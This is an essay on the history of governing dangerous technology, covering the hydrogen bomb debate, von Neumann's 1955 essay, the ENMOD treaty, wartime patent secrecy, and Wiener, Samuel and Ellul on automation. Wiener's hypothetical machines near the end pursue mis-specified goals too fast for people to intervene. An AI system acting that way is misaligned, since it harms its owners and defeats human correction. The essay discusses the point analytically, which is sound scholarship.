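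Supporters of the Super also used such comparisons. McMahon asked Truman what moral difference there was between one Super that scorched 1,000 square miles and 143 fission bombs that destroyed the same area. This was a serious challenge to anyone who accepted the existing stockpile, as the advisory committee did. DuBridge replied that if the country's moral position was already bad, the country should not make it worse. The Joint Chiefs of Staff said that a Soviet Super without an American one would be "intolerable", and Acheson, by then Secretary of State, asked how anyone could persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm "by example". Acheson's question is a strong objection to the majority annex, but a much weaker one to Fermi and Rabi's proposal, because their pledge depended on detecting tests.

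Truman approved the project on 31 January 1950 without trying the pledge, after a seven-minute meeting with Acheson, Lilienthal and the Secretary of Defense. He announced that the AEC would "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. A poll taken around that date found 73 per cent of Americans in favour and 18 per cent against, though about half would have preferred to try for an agreement with the Soviet Union first. An essay in The New York Review of Books notes that neither government ever raised the possibility of an alternative with the other, and suggests that they may have missed a great opportunity. The public could not have pressed for an alternative in time, because the debate had been secret until November 1949 and Truman then forbade officials and scientific advisers to discuss it.

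### What restraint would have cost

In early 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design in which a small fission explosion could ignite a fusion explosion of any size. The main tests soon followed. For comparison, the Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kilotons (15,000 tons of TNT).

| Date | Country | Test | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | Mike, the first large fusion explosion | 10 megatons |
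| November 1952 | United States | King, a very large fission bomb | 500 kilotons |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | "Joe 4", a bomb that drew part of its energy from fusion | A few hundred kilotons |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | Bravo, a design that aircraft could carry | 15 megatons |
| November 1955 | Soviet Union | First Soviet superbomb | A few megatons |

The physicist Herbert York, who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory in the 1950s, published *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* in 1975, after the government had declassified the advisory committee's report. He used these test dates to estimate how far following the committee's advice would have put the United States at a disadvantage. He assumed that the Soviet Union would have ignored American restraint, and that the United States would have kept improving its fission bombs and still had King by the end of 1952. He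 concluded that the Soviet Joe 4 test would have given the Soviet Union no advantage, but would have alarmed the Americans into a crash programme.

In York's worst plausible case, the Soviet Union tests its superbomb in November 1955, as it did, and the United States tests one between September 1955 and April 1956. He argued that a few months either way would not have mattered, because building a large number of weapons takes years after a first test, and the United States had more production capacity. In the case he thought most probable, the Soviet test slips to 1957 or 1958, because without the Mike test Soviet designers would not have learned that a much better design existed or had its fallout to analyse. York thought the chance that the delay would have led to an agreement to do without the weapon was much less than even, but he considered the benefit of such an agreement large enough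 to justify a small risk.

The estimate depends heavily on when someone would have had the Teller-Ulam idea. Teller and Ulam had it during calculations for George, a 1951 test that the United States had added to its programme in response to the first Soviet bomb. York expected that better computers and continued work on boosters would produce the same idea at least as fast after 1953, but nobody can predict when an invention will come. His point about fallout is also doubtful, since Soviet weapons scientists later said that they had failed to get useful samples from Mike. News of its size alone may have been enough to spur them on.

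York also had the benefit of hindsight. In October 1949 John Manley, the associate director of Los Alamos, told his staff that their ignorance of Soviet efforts was "so nearly complete" that they should stop assuming any Soviet timetable. York also measured security mainly by the balance of weapons. But if the Soviet Union had tested a superbomb first, Dean's worry about Western Europe might have proved right even while the American stockpile was larger.

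York's assumption about Soviet behaviour holds up well. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and his circle would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness and carried on regardless. The majority's example is therefore unlikely to have worked. Oppenheimer was probably wrong when he told Alvarez, over lunch during the October meeting, that the Soviet Union would not build the bomb if the United States did not. York makes a good case that the United States could safely have waited a few years, but he does not show that waiting would have prevented the weapon, and to that extent he agrees with Teller's letter.

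### "Technically sweet"

In 1954 the AEC held a hearing on whether Oppenheimer should keep his security clearance, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb was one of the charges. He had dropped that opposition after seeing the 1951 design. He explained that "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it", and that people argue about what to do with it only after the technical success, as they had with the atomic bomb. He could not imagine the 1949 report having the same tone if the committee had known then what it knew by 1951.

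In context, Oppenheimer's "technically sweet" remark mainly describes how he and his colleagues had behaved, though people often quote it as a scientist's creed. He did not say that they had been right. Elsewhere in the hearing he said that the new design left the military, political and "humane" problem of what to do with the bomb, so he did not think that technical success had settled everything. But the remark also helped his defence, because it made his opposition in 1949 look like a judgement about a poor design, which he had naturally changed when a better one appeared.

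The report does not fit that account very well. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* prints part of the cross-examination, in which the AEC's counsel, Roger Robb, asked whether the committee had opposed the Super at any time. Oppenheimer answered that it had not meant to oppose it permanently. Robb then read him the words "should never be produced", and Oppenheimer conceded that the annex had opposed the programme itself, not just a crash effort. The committee had also thought the weapon would probably work, and most of its reasons for refusing would have applied equally to an elegant design.

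Oppenheimer's remark accurately describes work on the atomic bomb. Galison and Bernstein found that virtually no scientist challenged its development before the defeat of Germany. Norris Bradbury, Oppenheimer's successor at Los Alamos, told his staff in October 1945 that another test explosion "might even be FUN". Bethe refused to join the hydrogen bomb project in 1949 and discussed the moral issue publicly in *The Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), but he later worked on the project. Yet scientists sometimes argued before the technical work had succeeded. Compton's panel had turned against the Super in 1945 while reporting that its technical prospects were good, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener had publicly refused to help with weapons work in 1947. The temptation Oppenheimer described was strong, but he had resisted it himself in 1949.

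The AEC withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance in June 1954. John von Neumann, who had wanted the Super and thought no weapon could be too large, had testified that Oppenheimer was loyal. Von Neumann published an essay on technology and survival in 1955.

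## Von Neumann's 1955 argument against prohibiting technology, and how it is read

John von Neumann was 51 when *Fortune*, an American business magazine, published his essay "Can we survive technology?" in June 1955. He was one of the leading mathematicians of the century and a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear weapons programme. In a note above the essay, the magazine's editors wrote that he came from Budapest, had joined the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton in 1933, and had advised the armed forces since 1940. He had taken leave from the Institute when President Eisenhower appointed him to the commission. The editors credited his computer MANIAC with a key part in building the hydrogen bomb. Scientists had also used it to study the weather, and the editors thought this research might help people control the climate.

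In *Book Review*, an essay on Ananyo Bhattacharya's biography *The Man From the Future*, Scott Alexander traces von Neumann's strong views on the Soviet Union to his early life. Communists took over Hungary when he was fifteen, and his rich Jewish family had to flee. The Nazis later ruined the German universities he had loved and killed people he knew. After the war he urged the United States to attack the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons before it had any of its own, which, as Alexander points out, proved unnecessary. His friend Stanislaw Ulam thought he tended to take "a too exclusively rational point of view" about historical events. The New Republic, reviewing the same biography, cautioned against assuming that he was right about the Cold War because he was right about mathematics.

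A prohibition on dangerous technology would have stopped some of von Neumann's own work, and he had wanted the hydrogen bomb, which the AEC's scientific advisers opposed in 1949. But his essay was not a defence of weapons. He wrote it for "The Fabulous Future: America in 1980", a series that *Fortune* commissioned from eminent people such as Adlai Stevenson and Chief Justice Earl Warren. Most of the contributors were optimistic about the future, and Ellenberg (2025), in *Americans to Celebrate*, identifies von Neumann's article as the exception.

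### An earth too small for its technology

Von Neumann thought the world was in crisis because it had become too small and too poorly organised for its technology. The industrial revolution had given people more energy, better means of control and faster communications. He argued that they had mostly used these to do larger things in the same time, rather than the same things in less time, because human habits and reaction times fix how long most undertakings take. For example, a merchant who once spent a season trading with the next province could now spend it trading with another continent.

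This growth in scale was fairly safe as long as there was room to expand. From the middle of the eighteenth century to the early twentieth, industry spread over more of the earth and countries became more closely integrated, which absorbed the tensions that new technology created. He called this room a safety factor and thought people had nearly used it up.

He saw the first signs in war. By 1940 even the larger countries of continental Western Europe were too small to survive a major defeat, and only Russia could. Nuclear weapons had made matters worse, since a minor invention might now decide a war before the other side could counter it. He wrote that existing nations would soon be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900.

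He then looked ahead to 1980. He expected nuclear power to make energy free within a few decades, automatic machines to take over much of industrial control and planning, and transport and communications to keep improving. He gave most space to the climate, and thought carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit. If the dust from the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa had stayed in the stratosphere for fifteen years instead of three, it might have cooled the world by six degrees. He inferred that people could change the climate deliberately, for instance by spreading a microscopic layer of coloured matter on polar ice to make the ice reflect less sunlight. This would cost about as much as building the railways had. The main difficulty was predicting the results, which he thought science would soon overcome.

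He argued that all these technologies are useful but can also destroy, and that people can use them to produce effects anywhere on earth. A government that knew how to bring rain to its own farms would know a good deal about how to keep rain from an enemy's. Even without an enemy, measures in the Arctic might change the weather in temperate countries, whose governments would have had no say. He concluded that the danger was intrinsic to technological power, not confined to a few perverse inventions, and that the more useful a technique could be, the more it could destabilise the world.

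Usefulness and danger are less closely linked than von Neumann suggests. Antibiotics are extremely useful and have not threatened the balance of power, while the AEC's advisers could find no peaceful use for the hydrogen bomb. Von Neumann would have answered that the bomb is one of many techniques for releasing nuclear energy, most of which are useful. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether a government can permit most of these techniques and forbid one.

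### Why he called prohibition a "pseudosolution"

About two-thirds of the way through the essay, von Neumann called inhibiting particular forms of technology that seem especially obnoxious a "pseudosolution" to the crisis. He gave three reasons, which people often treat as one.

One of von Neumann's reasons was that nobody can separate the parts of technology from one another. In the long run, the parts of technology and science are so intertwined that stopping one would require "a total elimination of all technological progress". In the short run, useful techniques are so close to harmful ones that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". As evidence, he said that officials who tried to keep military science separate from open science succeeded for perhaps half a decade, and did not intend the separation to last longer. He thought that dividing any field into useful and harmful subjects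 would probably fail within a decade.

MANIAC illustrates his point, since the same machine was used for bomb calculations and weather research, and a government could hardly have banned it to stop the first without losing the second. But the long-run version of the argument proves less than he claims. A weapon requires all its ingredients, so a government can prevent it by withholding just one. That ingredient must be hard to replace, and people who need it for other purposes must be able to do without it or use it under supervision. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan of 1946 treated uranium this way and left nuclear physics open to everyone. His argument therefore works best against bans on knowledge or general-purpose machines, and less well against bans on things that require a rare material or a large, visible plant.

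He also thought that a prohibition could not be enforced. He granted that military secrecy can be worthwhile for a few years, but a ban on a dangerous technology would have to last. Because harmful techniques are close to useful ones and have military value, any country that cheated would gain an advantage over those that complied. Enforcement would therefore have to be worldwide. An authority capable of it would need "such scope and perfection" that it could exist only if international problems had already been solved, so it could not be a means of solving them.

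This is his best argument, and the failure of the Baruch plan nine years earlier supports it. The American and Soviet governments could not create an authority over atomic energy because they did not trust each other, and with that trust they would have needed the authority much less. But the argument assumes that enforcement has to be nearly perfect, which is not true for some technologies. If a weapon matters only in large numbers, inspectors can miss a few and still keep everyone reasonably safe. Countries can also agree about one technology while disagreeing about everything else, and keeping a small agreement may make a larger one easier. Von Neumann treated trust as something countries either have or lack, though in practice they may have enough for some purposes and not for others.

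Von Neumann believed the most important reason not to prohibit technology was that prohibition is contrary to the ethos of the industrial age. By technology he meant invention and development, which he thought hardly separable from scientific inquiry, so he saw a ban on a technology as also a ban on trying to find things out. He called such a ban irreconcilable with "a major mode of intellectuality as our age understands it", and found it hard to imagine anyone imposing it successfully.

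He thought people might prohibit technology only if the disasters they feared had already happened and had left humanity completely disillusioned with technological civilisation. The two world wars had not done this, he argued, because industry had recovered remarkably fast after the second, especially in the worst-hit areas.

The recovery is good evidence that people want to replace factories they have lost, but weak evidence about whether they would accept a ban on one kind of weapon or experiment, because someone can welcome a rebuilt steelworks and still oppose building more hydrogen bombs. A prohibition would require complete disillusionment with technology only if it had to cover all technology, which von Neumann's argument that technologies are intertwined was supposed to establish. His appeal to the ethos of the age therefore depends more than he acknowledged on the claim that technologies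 cannot be separated. If governments can sometimes forbid one technology without forbidding the rest, they need much less public support than he supposed.

All three reasons concern prohibition, and he did not discuss a moratorium or a slower pace of development. Yet he wrote that "the crisis is due to the rapidity of progress" and to its probable further acceleration, and he ended by asking whether people could adjust quickly enough. Slowing technology down would give them more time. If the slower pace applied to a whole field, no one would have to separate the useful technologies in it from the harmful ones. He would probably have replied that a country that slowed down alone would lose to one that did not, so the enforcement problem would remain. But a short delay would be easier to enforce than a permanent ban, and he conceded, when discussing secrecy, that even a few years' gain can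 be important.

### What he proposed instead

Von Neumann thought eliminating war as "a means of national policy" would be a much more satisfactory solution than prohibition, but he was not confident it would happen. Practical arguments against war were stronger than ever, but they had looked strong before and had not prevented it. The emotional revulsion that followed the First World War had not survived a serious political crisis twenty years later, and he expected memories of the Second to fade in the same way.

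Von Neumann's objection about enforcement also seems to apply to ending war. If an authority able to ban a technology everywhere could exist only once countries had settled their differences, the same would be true of an authority able to ban war. He did not explain why he considered ending war a solution but not prohibition. Perhaps he thought that ending war would remove the danger and keep the benefits of technology, whereas prohibition would remove the benefits too. That would make ending war the better outcome, but it would not make it easier to achieve.

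Instead of prohibition, von Neumann thought people would have to rely on a long sequence of small, correct decisions, made from day to day or year to year. "For progress there is no cure", he wrote, and any search for "automatically safe channels" would end in frustration. He also predicted that people would exploit the power to control the climate once they had it, and that this would require new political forms and procedures, which he did not describe. He observed that technological changes had always transformed politics and that most people's first guesses about the result had been wrong.

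Von Neumann ended with qualified hope, because the human species had met similar tests before and seemed to have an inborn ability to come through them, "after varying amounts of trouble". By his own premises this is poor evidence, since people came through the earlier tests while they still had room to expand, and the essay begins by claiming that this room has gone. The reasoning also resembles Haldane's expectation in 1923 that disasters would teach people to govern themselves better, and it has the same weakness. Von Neumann also thought people would need patience, flexibility and intelligence.

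### Competing readings

Later writers have drawn different advice from the essay. Peter Hinssen, a business author, takes it as a case for letting technology develop in *For Progress, There Is No Cure* (2026). He quotes von Neumann's prediction that "the counsel of restraint is unlikely to be heeded" and calls this a fancy way of saying that "you can't and shouldn't stop technological evolution". He has also adopted the line that there is no cure for progress as a personal mantra, which he takes to mean that technological development is unstoppable. He adds that people should steer progress so that it serves humanity.

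In the sentence about restraint, von Neumann predicts that people are unlikely to exercise it, but gives no opinion on whether they should. A doctor may similarly think a patient is unlikely to stop smoking without approving of smoking. "Unlikely" is also weaker than "can't", and von Neumann had just described circumstances in which humanity might choose prohibition. Hinssen presents the sentence as the essay's conclusion, but it comes before the discussion of war and new political forms.

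Other passages support Hinssen better. Early in the essay von Neumann wrote that technologies are "always constructive and beneficial, directly or indirectly". If he meant that every technology does more good than harm, stopping any of them would leave people worse off, and Hinssen's "shouldn't" would follow. Near the end he again called technological evolution useful and constructive, though also dangerous. He also gave prohibition's conflict with the ethos of the age as one of his reasons for rejecting it. If he had thought that ethos mistaken, he would probably have called it an obstacle to prohibition rather than a reason against it.

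However, von Neumann cannot have meant that the benefits always outweigh the harms. In the sentence after his claim about benefits, he warned that technologies tend to increase instability. Later he described technology as "neutral all through", a means of control usable for any purpose, and warned that what people could do to the climate was "no index" to what they should do. The most consistent interpretation is that every technology brings some benefit, perhaps through a related technique, but may still do more harm than good. This makes the claim hard to refute, because one can always look for a less direct benefit. It also means that every prohibition gives up some benefit, which is a good reason to be careful with prohibitions but not to reject them all.

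Von Neumann's line that there is no cure for progress does not support Hinssen much either. People look for cures for diseases, so the phrase is an odd one for an admirer of progress to choose. In context, von Neumann is warning readers not to expect a single remedy that would make technology safe. The line also counts slightly against the idea of steering progress, if steering means choosing a safe direction once and keeping to it. Von Neumann had in mind something closer to correcting the course every day.

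*John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology*, a short online post, reads him roughly this way. It quotes the passage on small decisions and compares it to research on making AI safe. This reading fits his positive advice well, since he said that the only safety possible is relative and lies in day-to-day judgement. But he reached this advice by finding fault with other safeguards and asking what remained, and he introduced it with the word "apparently". He did not say who would make the decisions or how they would know which ones were correct. Mistakes also become more likely over a long sequence. If each decision had a 99 per cent chance of being right, a hundred decisions would have only about a 37 per cent chance of all being right. This matters a great deal when one mistake could start a nuclear war, but little when people can correct their mistakes.

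Relying on small decisions is compatible with restraint. Postponing a test, withholding a paper or refusing to fund a particular experiment can be a small, correct decision. Von Neumann ruled out prohibition as a way to resolve the crisis, but this leaves open whether limited restraint might be sensible in particular cases. His acceptance of military secrecy suggests he thought it sometimes was.

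One can also read the argument about the industrial ethos purely as description, with von Neumann reporting what people of his time value and predicting what they will do, without saying that they are right. This reading closely fits his wording, since he wrote of intellectual life "as our age understands it", found successful restraint "hard to imagine", and thought that advice in favour of it would probably fail. The exception fits too, because it specifies what would have to change before people behaved differently. Someone who believed that prohibition was wrong in itself would have had no reason to think that a disaster could make it acceptable.

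This is probably the best reading of that paragraph, but it does not cover the whole essay. Von Neumann was also advising readers, and he told them to rule out prohibition at the start. He had some influence over whether his forecast came true, too. As one of the AEC's five commissioners, he was among the people who would have received any advice to show restraint, so his prediction that nobody would listen was partly about himself. His record also suggests that he opposed restraint. According to Alexander, he pressed the government to build larger hydrogen bombs before the Russians could. But he did so out of fear of the Soviet Union, and someone can favour building a particular weapon against an enemy without believing that people should never stop any technology.

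Alexander comments that the closing passages sound like "the smartest man in the world admitting he's not sure what to do". This is fair as a joke about the last page, because von Neumann said it would be unreasonable to ask for a complete recipe, but it makes the essay seem emptier than it is. Alexander quotes the case against prohibition at length and then skips to the passage on small decisions, leaving out von Neumann's preference for ending war and his call for new political forms. The omitted passages show that von Neumann knew which outcome he wanted and what kind of change it would take, but not how to bring that change about. Most people who have written on the subject since have been in the same position.

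### Weather control and the treaty of 1977

Von Neumann's forecasts are some guide to how far to trust his judgement about what people will do with technology. His forecast of free energy has not come true. His two predictions about the climate are easier to test against his argument about restraint. He expected people to intervene deliberately in the climate within a few decades, on a scale hard to imagine in 1955, and he thought they would exploit the new powers once they had them, including in forms of climatic warfare that nobody had yet thought of.

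Von Neumann was right that weather modification would be exploited. In 1966, only eleven years after his essay, the United States began secretly seeding clouds over Southeast Asia to make rain as a weapon. The operation, called Popeye, ran until 1972, though the technique barely worked. *Perception-vs-Reality* (Reade 2024) describes it in an Air Force history journal. The Pentagon's deputy assistant secretary for the region first learned of the operation from a newspaper, according to *Popeye the Weatherman*, an essay on the episode. Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, denied the story, but in July 1972 the *New York Times* published a detailed account by the reporter Seymour Hersh.

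In the same month as Hersh's report, the US government renounced the hostile use of climate modification, even if such techniques proved feasible in future, according to FAS, the Federation of American Scientists. The United States and the Soviet Union began talks in 1974 and put forward identical drafts of a treaty in August 1975. These led to the United Nations' Environmental Modification Convention (1976), usually called ENMOD. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the General Assembly approved it in December 1976 by 96 votes to 8, with 30 abstentions. It opened for signature in May 1977, came into force in October 1978, and now has 78 parties. The US Senate consented to it in 1979 by 98 votes to none.

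ENMOD is not a counterexample to von Neumann's argument, even though two rival powers agreed to limit a technology with military value and no disaster had forced them to. He had written about bans on invention and development, and the treaty prohibits only hostile use. States may go on developing the techniques, and Article III protects their peaceful use and commits the parties to the fullest possible exchange of information about it. The negotiators distinguished between purposes and did not try to separate useful techniques from harmful ones, which von Neumann had said was impossible. The treaty comes closer to what he recommended, because it limits what countries may do in war without restricting research.

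Von Neumann wrote as though the only choices were to ban a technology, to end war altogether, or to manage from day to day, but a treaty against one way of waging war is a fourth. If countries can forbid a use and leave the technique free, then the difficulty of separating harmful techniques from useful ones is no obstacle, and the scientific ethos gives nobody a reason to object. However, a country that keeps the technique can break its promise quickly, and this matters more the better the technique works.

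The treaty is also weak. It applies only to techniques with "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects, and only when a state uses them to harm another party. The Red Cross gives the negotiators' definitions of these terms in a legal factsheet, the ICRC's *1976 Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Hostile Use* (2026):

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Widespread | Covering several hundred square kilometres |
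| Long-lasting | Lasting for months, or about a season |
| Severe | Seriously or significantly disrupting or harming people's lives, resources (natural or economic) or other assets |

Some states tried to clarify or remove these limits, in the original negotiations and later, but could not get a consensus. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action against itself. The parties have not held a review conference since 1992. When the Secretary-General asked in 2013 whether they wanted another, fewer than ten said yes. Von Neumann thought a worldwide ban would need an authority of great scope and perfection. The treaty has nothing like that, so it is not evidence that he was wrong about enforcement.

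Nobody has tested it hard either, because von Neumann was mistaken about the technology. Nobody can yet direct the climate or divert hurricanes. In 2024 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed studies of cloud seeding and found that estimates of extra rain or snow ranged from nothing to 20 per cent and that the effects were difficult to evaluate. Nine American states use the method, and ten have banned weather modification or considered doing so. GAO (2026) classifies solar geoengineering, which aims at the larger changes that interested von Neumann, as weather modification. Anyone who carries out weather modification in the United States has to notify the federal weather agency.

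The two superpowers therefore gave up something that had not proved worth much to either. Von Neumann's prediction that countries will exploit such powers was about techniques that work, and ENMOD is little evidence of what a government would do if it could reliably cause a drought in another country. It does show that governments can agree on a rule before a technology is powerful, when they lose little by giving it up. Von Neumann's exception, that people will accept restraint only after a catastrophe, does not cover an early agreement of this kind.

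### How long secrecy lasts

Von Neumann claimed that nobody can keep harmful techniques apart from useful ones for long. In support, he said that military secrecy works for perhaps half a decade. He offered no figures, but he had worked with secret information for fifteen years, and his estimate fits the best-known case, the Soviet Union's test of an atomic bomb four years after Hiroshima.

*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, by the economist Daniel Gross (2022), provides better evidence about a large number of ordinary secrets. It studies the wartime American policy of ordering inventors to keep their patent applications secret. Congress gave the Patent Office this power in July 1940. Four government agencies reviewed applications that seemed related to defence, and if any one of them recommended secrecy, the Patent Office stopped examining the application and forbade the inventor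 to disclose it. The inventor could offer the invention to the government but could not appeal, and eventually faced up to two years in prison for disobeying. The Patent Office issued about 11,200 of these orders, covering roughly one in 25 applications filed during the war, and lifted nearly all of them on 30 November 1945.

To find out whether the policy had kept secrets, Gross identified 1,143 word stems that first appeared in the title of a patent filed between 1940 and 1945. He counted how often they later appeared in the text of other patents and in books scanned by Google. Before 1945, words from secret patents were no more common than words from the others. From 1945, use of the words from secret patents jumped, and it stayed higher for at least the next decade. Words from patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open showed no such jump in the books. Gross concludes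 that the policy was effective at keeping sensitive technology out of public view.

The method has limits. The end of the war also ended other kinds of secrecy and gave newspapers much more to write about, so publicity may explain part of the jump. Gross's shorter account of the study lists "radar", "fission" and "penicillin" as examples of the words, but physicists had been using "fission" in print since 1939. Counting words in published books also cannot show whether spies learned the secrets. But it is a reasonable test of whether inventors obeyed the orders and whether the public learned what they had invented, and in both respects the secrecy seems to have held.

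This neither confirms nor refutes von Neumann's figure. The oldest orders had been in force for a little over five years when they ended, close to his half a decade, but they ended because officials lifted them, not because the secrets had leaked. That agrees with his remark that nobody intends such secrecy to last, but leaves open how long it could have lasted. A few orders continued for much longer. Of the secret applications that Gross could identify and that later became patents, 93 per cent were patented by 1950, but two on cryptography were not patented until 2000. Fewer than 800 orders were still in force at the end of 1945, most of them on nuclear energy, and Gross left the patents of the atomic bomb project out of his analysis. His results are therefore least informative about the secrets that mattered most to von Neumann. Even so, "never more than transient" is too strong, at least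 for the text of a particular invention. That is separate from whether a rival discovered the same thing independently, which matters more for a ban on a technology.

Gross's findings support von Neumann's claim that useful and harmful techniques lie close together. The fields with the highest share of secret patent applications included radar, synthetic rubber and catalytic cracking, a way of making fuel, and most of these fields had commercial as well as military value. At the height of the war, officials sealed more than half of the new applications in the most affected fields. Hiding what might help the enemy meant also hiding much that would have helped other inventors and customers.

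Gross measured some of the harm this did. Firms that had received many secrecy orders in a field were less likely to patent in it after the war, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small firms and those without government research contracts. About a tenth of the new chemical terms from ordinary patents appeared as products in the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont, but almost none of those from secret patents did in 1944 or 1946. The difference had disappeared by 1949. Later inventors also built less on patents that had stayed secret for a long time. Among firms without research contracts, a secret patent filed in 1940 was less likely ever to be cited than one filed in 1945, which had been secret for only a few months. The gap was nearly 15 per cent after Gross allowed for differences between years and fields. It came mainly from patents filed three or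 four years afterwards and then faded, so some follow-on inventions seem never to have been made, though the original ideas survived. De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, found a similar loss of inventions from orders under the Invention Secrecy Act, the peacetime law that Congress passed in 1951.

Secrecy differs from prohibition because a firm under a secrecy order could still develop its invention and sell it to the government. Von Neumann nevertheless used secrecy as evidence about prohibition, and that evidence fits his argument only in part. Officials separated sensitive inventions from open ones for about five years. This harmed useful work, but it didn't require a world authority because officials needed to control only their own inventors. Five years would be a long time for someone who wanted to finish a safety test or negotiate a treaty, though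 of little use to someone who wanted to suppress a technology for good.

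## Wiener, Ellul, Jonas and their critics on governing technology, 1947 to 1988

### Wiener's refusal to share his work

Wartime secrecy orders let officials decide what inventors had to withhold. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had worked on an automatic anti-aircraft gun, thought scientists should have a say in that decision. After the war, a researcher on a guided missile project at an aircraft company asked him for one of his wartime papers. Wiener refused, and the *Atlantic Monthly* published his letter of refusal in January 1947.

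In *A Scientist Rebels*, Wiener (1947) granted that scholars customarily give information to anyone who seriously asks for it, but argued that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown this was not always innocent. He thought spreading knowledge of a weapon made its use practically certain, and that the atomic scientists had given unlimited power to the people they least trusted with it. Guided missiles, in his view, could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would protect nobody at home. He also disliked military secrecy, which he expected to make scientists irresponsible and eventually destroy science, and he would not accept a censorship "in which I do not participate".

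Wiener was wrong about missiles, because within a decade armies had guided ones for shooting down bombers, which was also the purpose of his own wartime gun. He was more realistic about his refusal, admitting that the company could get the paper elsewhere with enough effort and that his protest was only "pro forma". In *Pure Science*, an article in an American Trotskyist newspaper, Fenwick (1947) called the refusal honourable but "of limited utility", and thought that less scrupulous critics had argued more consistently than Wiener. Unlike Wiener, the physicists who kept back their graphite measurement in 1940 withheld something that the Germans did not have.

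Wiener did not think scientists could suppress a whole field. In *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, an extract from his book *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) called the moral position of the founders of the new science of control and communication "not very comfortable". He argued that trying to suppress the field would only leave it to the most irresponsible and venal engineers. The best the founders could do, he thought, was to explain to the public where the work was leading and keep their own research as far as possible from war. In his 1956 autobiography, quoted in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017), he described this as a move from secrecy to "the greatest publicity".

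Wiener therefore thought that individuals were right to refuse but had no hope of stopping a technology by doing so. These views are consistent if the purpose of refusing is to avoid taking part in a wrong. They don't settle what a government should do, and Wiener said little about that.

### Machines that act before people can correct them

By 1960 Wiener was worried mainly about speed. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, reports that American manufacturers used only seven general-purpose digital computers in 1951 but about 7,500 ten years later. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, rejected both the common, reassuring belief that nothing could come out of a machine that its makers had not put in and the conclusion that people could therefore always interfere with it.

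His main evidence was a program for playing checkers (draughts). It scored each possible move by adding up numerical weights for things like the number of pieces and how freely they could move. It periodically stopped playing and worked out which weights would have fitted the games it had won better than those it had lost. After ten to twenty hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

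Wiener accepted that people could in principle understand any machine they built, but he thought they might take much longer to understand what it was doing than the machine took to do it. A driver who sees a wall too late will hit it even if the brakes work. He concluded that understanding should develop at the same rate as performance ("pari passu"). This is close to the idea of pacing, although he did not say how anyone would slow the machines down if understanding fell behind.

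Speed matters more when a machine has the wrong goal. Wiener imagined a bottle factory that runs automatically to maximise output and bankrupts its owner, who learns too late that production should have stopped six months earlier. He also imagined a machine that learns from war games how to conduct nuclear war. If the rules for winning the games differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points and sacrifice the country's survival. He wrote that people who cannot intervene in time "had better be quite sure" that the purpose they have put into the machine is the one they really desire. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) treats this sentence as an early statement of the problem of aligning AI with human values.

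He ended with science, which develops so slowly that individual scientists see only a small part of the process they serve. He argued that even someone who believes some knowledge is better than none has no right to make the "naive assumption" that the faster people use their new powers, the better.

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the checkers program, published a refutation in *Science* that September, partly reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer specified. He argued that anyone who believed otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

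Samuel was right that the programmer, not the computer, remains responsible. But Wiener's bottle factory example does not depend on the machine having a will. The factory does exactly what its owner asked, and the harm comes from consequences that the owner did not work out in time. Samuel came close to conceding this when he allowed for subsidiary intentions. A programmer can write a rule without knowing everything that follows from it, as Samuel did when he wrote a program that found moves he had not.

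Twenty years later, in draft comments on Wiener's papers, Samuel (1981) accused him of "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and wrote that the fears had proved "largely unjustified" and that the computer had contributed a great deal to progress. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* likewise says that Wiener's prophecies did not come true. Samuel's verdict was reasonable for the computers of 1981, most of which kept records and did calculations under close supervision. But Wiener's warning applies only when a machine acts too fast for people to check and they can't undo the result. Few machines met that condition in those decades, so their record does little to refute him. Samuel also thought that Wiener would have worried far more if he had foreseen how powerful computers would become.

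In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a late interview with U.S. News & World Report, Wiener blamed the danger on "intellectual laziness", meaning that people did not bother to learn what machines could and could not do. Samuel's view on this point was similar.

### Ellul and the one best way

Wiener thought people could still keep control of their machines if they took the trouble. Jacques Ellul, a French professor of history and sociology, doubted that people were still making the choices. In *The Technological Society* (1964), the American edition of a book he published in France in 1954, Ellul wrote of the technical world that "it is vanity to pretend it can be checked or guided".

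Ellul used *technique* to mean all the methods, in any field, that people have arrived at rationally and that are the most efficient available. He included machines, but also propaganda, police work and office management.

Ellul argued that once people can measure how well each method works, they adopt the most efficient one automatically, and no more choose it than they choose whether 4 is greater than 3. In his view, the person who seems to decide is only "a device for recording effects and results". He also thought that progress needs no particular inventor, because it comes from many small improvements, and once these have accumulated, almost anyone who works on the next problem will solve it. One scientist's refusal would therefore make no difference.

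Ellul then argued that people who resist will lose. An army or a political party that keeps to traditional methods while its rivals use the most effective ones must either adopt those too or be defeated. The argument extends von Neumann's worry about countries cheating on a ban to every part of life. It is more convincing than the comparison with arithmetic, because it requires only that some people admire efficiency and that the others have to compete with them.

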